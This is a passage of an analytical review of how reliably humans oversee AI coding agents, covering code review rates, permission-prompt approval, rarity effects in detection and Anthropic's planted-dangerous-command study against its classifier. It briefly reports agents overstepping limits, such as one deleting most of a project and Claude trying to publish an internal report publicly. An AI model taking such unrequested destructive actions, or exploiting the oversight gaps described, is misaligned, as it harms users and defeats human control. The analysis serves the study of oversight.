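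The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Stamus Networks' *What the 2025 SANS Detection Response Survey Reveals* reports survey findings about alert fatigue, then recommends the company's own product. Vectra AI's *What We Learned from Analyzing Millions of Alerts* uses the company's alert data to argue for AI that picks out the real risks. Their numbers may be accurate, but a count of alerts or a feeling of overload doesn't show how many attacks analysts stop, so these sources are weak evidence about human checking.

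### What automated triage leaves for people

Automated triage sorts or closes alerts before an analyst sees them, which changes the base rate as well as the workload. If the Illinois system blocked almost none of the alerts from successful attacks, it raised their share of the remaining alerts from about one in 13,000 to one in 7,100, which is still extremely low. The remaining alerts are also likely to be harder to judge, since software can most easily remove the obvious ones. An analyst's detection rate could therefore fall even as the queue gets shorter.

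Some triage software groups similar alerts, asks an analyst to label each group, and applies the label to later alerts automatically. One careless label could then close thousands of alerts that no person has seen. Software that learns from analysts' past decisions can also copy their mistakes. Kersten and colleagues note that the quality of one such tool depends on that of the analysts it learned from. If it had learned from the Eindhoven interns who distrusted JA3 alerts, it might have closed those alerts too.

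*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that machine-learning tools of this kind are "end of pipe" solutions, because they process a large volume of alerts without reducing it at the source. It cites research suggesting that overly broad detection rules create much of the unnecessary work.

A better rule helped the Illinois centre detect cryptocurrency mining. In one of the four attacks that its network alerts missed, an intruder used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The centre then wrote a rule to detect mining. When someone later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, the rule produced a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts in total, and the centre caught the mining.

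## Approval rates in code review and coding-agent prompts

Unlike doctors and security analysts, programmers mostly approve work that nothing has flagged. A code reviewer can send a finished change back for corrections, but a coding agent carries out a step as soon as the user approves it at a permission prompt.

In code review, the usual sign of approval is a merge, which adds the change to the shared software. A merge isn't quite the same as a click on "approve", because a reviewer who finds a fault often asks the author to fix it and then merges the corrected version. The record then shows an approval even though the reviewer caught the fault. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that maintainers of Galaxy, a scientific software project, merged 86.8% of pull requests that had a requested reviewer and 86.3% of those that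 didn't. The median time to merge was 0.64 days with a requested reviewer and 0.28 days without one. The merge rate could be the same whether the reviewers corrected many faults or none.

### How often people merge agents' work

Much of the research on agent-written pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub. Merge rates vary a lot depending on which requests researchers count. For GitHub's Copilot agent, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 45%, and *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68%. The higher figure covers only closed requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 61% of 11,048 closed agent requests in popular projects.

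Comparisons with human authors depend on which projects the requests come from. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared changes to the files that software teams use to set up servers and networks:

| Who wrote the change | Merge rate | Difference from human authors | Difference within the same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | – | – |
| Agent, not disclosed | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
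| Agent, disclosed | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the month and the tool involved. Overall, maintainers merged undisclosed agent changes more often than human ones, but within a given project they merged them less often. More of the agent changes must therefore have gone to projects that merge nearly everything. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar finding that maintainers merged pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, less often than human ones from the same authors.

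A lower merge rate doesn't prove that reviewers were stricter. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises studies of rejected agent pull requests, which found that most rejections involved reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, or failed builds and tests. Most of the rejected requests had no inline review comments. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes dominated the outcome. Reviewers may have trusted familiar names instead of reading the code, or familiar contributors may have sent better code.

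### Whether anybody reviewed the change

GitHub also records reviews and comments, which are more direct evidence of checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written requests. Again, much of this comes from the choice of projects, since in projects with both agent and human requests, 28.9% of the agents' requests and 34.5% of the human ones had no review. Many of the reviewers were AI systems, but the paper's counts imply that at least one person reviewed 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

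In those reviews, about 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human requests. The researchers classed most of the rest as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it overstates how much people evaluated the code.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *On Autopilot?*. No person other than the submitter had commented on or reviewed 79.0% of the merged requests that people submitted with an agent's help, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. The figure was under 2% for merged requests submitted from an agent's own account.

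The way the study counts reviewers probably explains why most AI-assisted work appears to go unreviewed while nearly everything an agent submits itself appears to be reviewed. The person who set an agent to work counts as an outside reviewer if the agent submits the change from its own account, but not if that person submits the same change under their own name. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes the same ambiguity. Independent review has become more common if the agent is regarded as the author, but has sharply declined if it is regarded as only a tool. The people who run agents may check the code well, since they know what they asked for, but they may also be keen to finish.

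Gao and colleagues suggest that people may give agents the easier tasks, which would need less discussion. Contributors with no earlier code in the project had their AI-assisted changes merged in an average of 0.18 days (a little over four hours), compared with 3.68 days for changes written without AI. Most of that time is probably waiting, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading. A fast merge can still involve discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' requests faster than human ones, yet four of the five agents received more comments per request than people did.

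### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one medium-sized software company over time, which avoids the problem of comparing different projects. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

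| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

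As the workload grew, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Multiplying the growth in volume by the fall in the commented share suggests that reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many requests in total. This looks more like a shortage of attention than boredom with reviewing, though a reviewer could also read a request carefully and approve it without comment.

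The company coped with the surge mainly by letting changes bypass human review rather than by reviewing them faster. In 2026, the slowest tenth of changes that a person commented on took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with 63 hours before the surge.

We would expect steady merge and revert rates if quality had held up, but thinner review that lets more faults through could produce almost the same rates. Quality may have held up because the AI-written code was as good as the old code, or because the AI reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch.

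Suppose 5 of every 100 changes are faulty. Reviewers catch two, and colleagues later notice and revert one of the three that get through. If reviewers instead catch only one and colleagues still revert one, the revert rate is unchanged and the merge rate rises by at most one point, but the number of unnoticed faults rises from two to three per 100 changes. If the company also makes twice as many changes, it has three times as many unnoticed faults as before. Colleagues might well notice a smaller share of the faults that get through, because fewer of them have read the code.

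Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. In the week after an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may have been busier overall. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to appear.

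Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate, and to 36% for requests with detected AI use. Regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183% over the same period, so the total number of comments may not have fallen. AI-written code may also be wordier, which would lower comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful.

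### Approval rates at permission prompts

Permission prompts have higher approval rates than code review. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These figures only cover actions that trigger a prompt. The agent can read and search files without asking, and users can tell it not to ask about certain commands.

Refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions as the models improved. The mix of users probably changed too, since some had moved to the automated checking that Anthropic introduced in March. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so they may not be comparable.

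Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate as high as 97% suggests many users are clicking by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, since a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of prompts if fewer than 3% deserved a refusal. Anthropic tested this more directly in a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

Surveys provide some evidence of reflexive approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey asked about seven types, so the 61% would include someone who did this for only one harmless type. But developers working on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review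 than other developers for six of the seven types. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were no more careful than those who didn't, after adjusting for how much they used agents.

Some of these developers may rely on code review as a later check. A reviewer can still reject bad code, but review doesn't help if an action has already deleted a folder or sent a password to a stranger. Interviewees and survey participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had stopped reviewing the information in prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns that repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit or a need to keep moving, not growing trust. Software that learns from a user's past approvals which actions to allow automatically could turn a tired user's clicks into a permanent policy.

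### Why users reject plans more often than steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rejection rate for individual steps. If the same people account for both figures, they are willing to refuse an agent when the question seems worth their attention. A plan describes the goal, which the user knows about, in ordinary language. A permission prompt may show only a long command, which the user has to relate to the goal.

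But plans may just need changing more often. An early plan is the agent's first attempt at what the user wants, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision. Once the user has approved a plan, the steps that carry it out should surprise them less. A single task can also produce several rejections if the agent revises its plan and resubmits it.

Plans also contain more decisions than steps do. If a plan bundled 16 independent decisions, and users objected to each with a probability of 3%, they would object to something in about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users would then be equally strict about plans and steps, and the whole difference would come from the number of decisions in each. Real decisions aren't independent or equally important, so this is only an illustration. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than those who don't.

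The 39% figure also does not show that users judge plans well, because Anthropic reports no expert review of their decisions like those researchers have done with drug alerts.

### Standing permissions

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands (text instructions to the computer) to run without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow and sensible, such as one that allows a code-formatting tool. Others allow any command that runs Python, which permits nearly everything because an agent can write any program in Python and then run it. Anthropic reports that 5% have rules allowing every shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, but it is unclear whether these are shares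 of all users or only of those with rules.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In those sessions the user approves everything in advance, so none of the actions count toward the approval rate.

Standing permissions also change what the approval rate on the remaining prompts means. Suppose a user sees 200 prompts and refuses six, a 97% approval rate. If they add a rule that allows 100 harmless commands they had always approved, they will see 100 prompts and still refuse six. Their approval rate falls to 94%, which makes them look stricter even though their decisions haven't changed. A broad rule can instead raise the rate by also removing prompts for dangerous commands, leaving mostly prompts that the user is right to approve.

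On this reasoning, the spread of narrow rules should have pushed the overall approval rate down, yet it rose. Users may have been approving prompts less carefully, but broad rules or a better agent would also explain the rise. Later figures will be even harder to compare. Anthropic said in an October 2026 update that automated checking would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, so users will see far fewer prompts.

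### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes under manual approval and automated checking. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model scored the actions in each session from 0 to 10 on both how much harm they did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

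Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that level which the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checking. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution or kind of work. The sample also included only flagged sessions, and the system may have flagged one mode more often than the other. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, perhaps because automated sessions run longer. Flagged harm would then occur in about 6 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 in every 10,000 automated ones, and the automated mode's advantage would disappear. These flagging rates are invented, as Anthropic doesn't give the real ones.

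The AI grader could also have made mistakes that favoured one mode. For example, if it treated a click on "approve" as an explicit request, it would have missed some of the harm under manual approval. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the comparison to support making automated checking the default.

Even if the difference is real, careless clicking may not be the cause. Standing permissions still apply under manual approval, while automated checking sets aside the broadest ones, so some of the harmful actions in the "manual" sessions may have run without any prompt. The comparison tells us more about how people use manual approval in practice, including the shortcuts they take, than about how well they judge the prompts they see.

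### Prompts that users can't judge

Some prompts don't contain enough information for even a careful user to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that hadn't led to a demonstrated attack. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

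Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough about what the action would do (some had both problems). One Cursor user, for instance, turned off protection against deletion so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These counts can't show how often approval fails, because nobody files a public report when a prompt works or an agent does no damage. Opaque prompts may also be undercounted, since a user who didn't understand a command may not realise this was the problem. Zhong and colleagues were also building a file system designed to fix the faults they describe. But the individual cases still show how approval can fail even when the user reads the prompt carefully.

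In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a single line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The approval menu also offered to stop asking about the editing command Codex had used. A programmer could work out what the line did, but it would take much longer than the two or three seconds most people would want to spend on changing a word.

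A short command such as "python3 setup.py" can be worse. It looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. Unless they open the file, someone who reads the prompt carefully and someone who clicks straight away would both approve a malicious file as readily as a harmless one.

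## Experiments in which the right answer is known

To calculate a detection rate, researchers must know which items were faulty. System records don't show this, and expert reviewers can disagree about it. Researchers avoid the problem if they plant the faults themselves, as Kersten and colleagues did with their simulated attacks. They then know every right answer before the reviewer starts and can count misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

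Researchers can also decide how common the faults are and when each one appears, which helps to separate causes that tend to occur together at work. But people in an experiment often have nothing at stake, and may know that somebody is watching.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. They had in mind security staff looking for knives in luggage and doctors looking for tumours in mammograms, both of which are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's summary in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

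Psychologists already knew that people miss rare signals when they monitor a display for a long time. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in those older experiments were brief, so someone whose attention drifted could miss one completely. A mammogram, like a permission prompt, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

Other researchers have found the low-prevalence effect in many kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists letters, driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions. Training doesn't seem to prevent the effect, since Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013).

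Very rare targets are difficult to study in a laboratory because a researcher needs 20,000 images to show somebody 20 targets at a rate of one in a thousand. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of hand luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data covered about 200 million searches and 78 banned items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

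Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. That curve accounted for 92% of the variation in detection. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliarity, though, because players who have rarely seen an item may not know what it looks like. The rare items may also have been harder to see.

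The game shows that the rarity of each type of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets in general. A player might often find banned items and still miss most of the rare ones. Mitroff gives a medical example in which about one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Similarly, someone answering permission prompts might refuse a few requests every day because the agent has misunderstood the task, yet go months without seeing one that would send a password to a stranger.

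### Hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many people who missed a rare tool had seen it. Someone who has pressed the "no" key hundreds of times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for tools among blurred photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key during the next image to reverse their last answer.

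| Images containing a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed at first, with the key | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups' first answers were similar, so having the key hadn't made people more careful. But the group with the key corrected well over half of their misses when tools were rare, and 94% of all their corrections were of misses. The group without the key also seemed to know when they had made a mistake. They spent 161 milliseconds longer on the image after a missed rare tool than on the image before it, although nobody had told them about the miss.

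Fleck and Mitroff's results support the claim that hasty answers cause much of the effect of rarity in a fast task. They conclude, more strongly, that rarity doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Even after corrections, though, people missed 10% of rare tools and 4% of common ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real effect of that size.

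The explanation also works less well for slower tasks. People in this experiment answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff doubt that haste explains radiologists' misses. In harder searches, such as X-ray images of luggage, other researchers have found the effect much harder to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts. Researchers made people wait before answering, split the display into two halves, and used an eye tracker to show people which areas they hadn't looked at yet. If haste were the only cause, making people wait should have removed the effect.

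Approving a command in two or three seconds is closer to Fleck and Mitroff's task than to reading a mammogram. So some people who approve a dangerous command probably realise their mistake a moment later. By then the command may have deleted the files, and they have no key to reverse their answer as participants in the experiment did.

### A higher threshold or a wandering mind

One change of instructions did remove the effect. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people had to pick the item that looked *most like* the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. When a target was there, they frequently picked it, even if targets were rare. But when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. People could apparently find the rare target and then decide that it wasn't one.

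This fits the raised threshold that Caruso and colleagues found. They expect nearly all future experiments to show a shift in the same direction, with a standardised size anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5. They are less certain how the rarity of targets affects people's ability to tell them from other items. Their prediction range includes both a moderate fall and a moderate rise, so rarity may well make people worse at this in some tasks. They had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

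Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably in how far they shifted, but telling people after every answer whether they were right was associated with an extra shift of about 0.97, more than half the average shift of 1.80. Caruso and colleagues think that repeatedly being told "no" was correct teaches people how rare the targets are. In experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. In a mammography task, researchers reversed the effect by giving people feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed.

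Feedback isn't always necessary, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found a miss rate of 31%. It's also unclear what counts as feedback for somebody approving an agent's commands. No message tells them whether they were right, but they can see that nothing has gone wrong. Laboratory feedback reveals a miss immediately, whereas the harm from a bad approval at work may appear weeks later or never, so a miss can look just like a correct approval. Approvers could therefore come to believe that faults are even rarer than they are.

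Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a different cause. Their volunteers each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in 50% for 33 others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, target rarity added little to the prediction of misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

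Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains everything, and their false-alarm results support that caution. People whose minds wandered missed more Ts and also reported more Ts that weren't there. But people made fewer false alarms when targets were rare, and they should have made more if rare targets caused misses only by making minds wander. A higher threshold predicts fewer false alarms.

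Another difficulty is that volunteers reported mind wandering after they had answered, so a miss could have influenced the report. The researchers withheld feedback to prevent this, but Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers often knew about their misses without any. This influence is more likely because people in the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a T, but there was no clear difference after displays that didn't. Nobody could know in advance which displays would contain a T, so their minds should have wandered equally often before both kinds. There were fewer displays with a T, so the result may just be chance, but finding the T may also have made people say they had been concentrating.

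The two explanations have different implications for approvals. Warning reviewers that a miss would be very serious may help if they have raised their threshold. It may not help much if their attention has wandered, because then they are not weighing the consequences at all.

### Alarms that are often wrong

In these searches, people had to find the target unaided. Related experiments give people an alarm and vary how often it is right. In a classic example, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students respond to alarms while working on another task. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or to nearly none.

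Matching can be a rubber stamp, even though it looks sensible. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, true and false alarms look the same, and a person responds to 25% of all alarms. They will respond to a quarter of the true alarms and a quarter of the false ones, so their detection rate equals their false rejection rate. The same holds if 75% of alarms are true and the person responds to 75%. Their override rate is only 25%, which would look very good in a hospital's records, but they still can't tell true alarms from false ones.

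Matching can also lead to large losses. Suppose that ignoring a true alarm loses 10 points and responding to a false one loses 1. Out of 100 alarms, 25 of them true, someone who responds to all of them loses 75 points, someone who responds to none loses 250, and someone who matches loses about 206. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, the best choice under the threshold rule is to respond to all or none, depending on the size of the two losses. Doctors and security analysts can do better because they can use patient records or network logs to tell true alerts from false ones.

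### Cancers inserted into a screening service

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the low-prevalence effect in experts doing their normal job. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under fictitious names, into the workload of 14 breast radiologists at a large teaching hospital. Each mammogram went to only one radiologist. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They learned a case was planted only if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

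The cases arrived slowly, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this stage ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases in that session had cancer.

| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

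The difference in missed cancers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in healthy cases plausibly could be. All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The second result is weaker evidence because those eight cancers had six readers in the laboratory and only one in the clinic. Still, radiologists at the same hospital could clearly see most of the cancers that they or their colleagues had missed.

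The 30% depends on which cases were chosen, so it can't be taken as the hospital's usual miss rate. Some of the planted cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as normal, one or two years before another mammogram revealed the cancer. The comparison between the two settings is more reliable because it uses the same cases in both.

The radiologists' thresholds moved much less than the threshold rule alone would predict. If misses and false alarms remain as serious as before, raising the share of cancers from 0.3% to 50% should lower the threshold by a factor of more than 300. On the usual assumption of two normal curves, the rates in the table imply that it changed by a factor of about two. Perhaps people adjust only partly to rarity, or perhaps mistakes mattered differently to them in the laboratory, where a missed cancer couldn't hurt a patient.

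On the same assumption, the radiologists' threshold in normal work was roughly right for someone who considers a missed cancer about 270 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. This is a rough estimate from 100 cases, but it suggests that the radiologists were far from careless. They missed 30% of the cancers even though they flagged a fifth of the planted healthy cases.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had nothing else to do, while in the clinic they had their usual work and interruptions. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder when they think the patients are real. But a motivated radiologist can still be tired or distracted. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have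 been worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic. With 50 cases of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

A cleaner comparison would be hard to make. Radiologists in a real clinic would notice if half the mammograms suddenly showed cancer. In a laboratory, they would have to read thousands of normal mammograms to reproduce the real rate.

Some medical studies have found that rarity had no effect. Evans and colleagues discuss one by Gur and colleagues, in which rarity didn't change radiologists' overall ability to separate diseased from healthy cases. That is consistent with Evans's own result, because a radiologist with the same ability but a higher threshold for reporting disease will miss more cancers. A reanalysis of Gur's data also found a change in the radiologists' confidence ratings. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is harder to reconcile with the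 other findings. It reports that even novices didn't miss rare lesions more often than common ones, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran the experiment closest to everyday approval of an AI agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

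Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated classifier that it was about to make the default, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's totals are enough to fill in all four combinations:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of those that it missed. The testers were therefore less useful where a second check was most needed, perhaps because the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

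Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. The testers' decline may be alert fatigue, but even early in a session they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Most of the misses would have remained if Anthropic had prevented the decline.

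We don't know why so many testers approved the command so early. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. If the vendor had shown testers the command again at the end and asked whether it was safe, the answers would have helped separate inattention from lack of knowledge.

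### How much weight the tester study can bear

The testers were paid to complete a session in a disposable environment, on code that wasn't theirs, so they had much less reason to read a prompt than a programmer who might lose a month of work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The command had also replaced an unrelated prompt, so it may have looked out of place. A real agent is more likely to propose something harmful as a plausible step in the task. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed.

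Anthropic had an interest in the result, as it did in its comparison of flagged sessions. It doesn't give examples of the commands or explain who chose them. If they resembled the destructive actions that the classifier was built to block, the 89% figure may overstate how well the classifier works. An outside test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gives some reassurance. It used synthetic attacks designed to defeat the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

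The testers would look effective only after correcting for a very large bias. Chance alone can't explain the low catch rate, since with 1,053 people the margin of error is only about two percentage points. Even if programmers protecting their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost 60% of them.

The announcement doesn't report how often testers refused *harmless* commands, and we need that rate to judge whether they were rubber-stamping. Claude Code users in general refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands throughout a session, their d′ fell from about 0.9 early on to about 0.2 after 50 prompts, and 0.2 is close to rubber-stamping.

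But their false refusals may have fallen as well. If they wrongly refused 5% of harmless commands early on and 1% later, their d′ would have been about 0.7 at both times. They would have become more reluctant to refuse any command, but no worse at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the refusal rates for ordinary prompts in the same sessions. The comparison with the classifier has the same problem, because a classifier can block more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything.

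Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If the vendor always placed it about halfway through a session, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts were the ones with the longest sessions. They may have reached more prompts because they clicked through them quickly, and they might have approved the command at any point. Random timing would solve most of this problem if the vendor also dealt with sessions that ended before the command was due. The number of testers at each stage matters too. If only 100 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, a 5% refusal rate would mean that five people refused, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

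### Separating rarity from volume and time

Each of these studies compares two conditions, but some of the conditions differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Comparison | Detection rates | What else may have differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | Tools in 1% or 50% of images | 70% and 93% | How many tools people had seen |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | Tools in 2% or 50% of images | 69% and 90% | Length of the block: 1,000 images or 200 |
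| Mitroff and Biggs | Items seen under 0.15% or over 1% of the time | 27% and 92% | The items themselves |
| Evans and colleagues | Cancer in about 1% or 50% of cases | 70% and 88% | Clinic or laboratory |
| Anthropic | After 50 or more prompts, or early in the session | 5% and 17% | Expected rarity, and possibly the people |

The laboratory studies best isolate the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues randomly assigned people to rare or common targets and gave everyone the same number of displays, so neither volume nor session length can explain why the low-prevalence group missed more. Fleck and Mitroff's rare block was five times as long as the common one, which could have made people more tired. But half did the rare block first and half did it last, and the order made no systematic difference, so fatigue from the earlier blocks probably wasn't the main cause.

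None of these studies isolates the effect of volume. That would require randomly giving some reviewers more items per hour than others while keeping the share of faulty items the same. The mammography study came closest to keeping the daily workload at its normal level, but it didn't compare busy days with quiet ones.

Anthropic's study is the only one in the table designed to show what happens as a session goes on, but its result doesn't separate the effect of fatigue from that of dangerous commands being rare. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row is probably more tired than at the start, and also has better reason to think that dangerous ones are rare.

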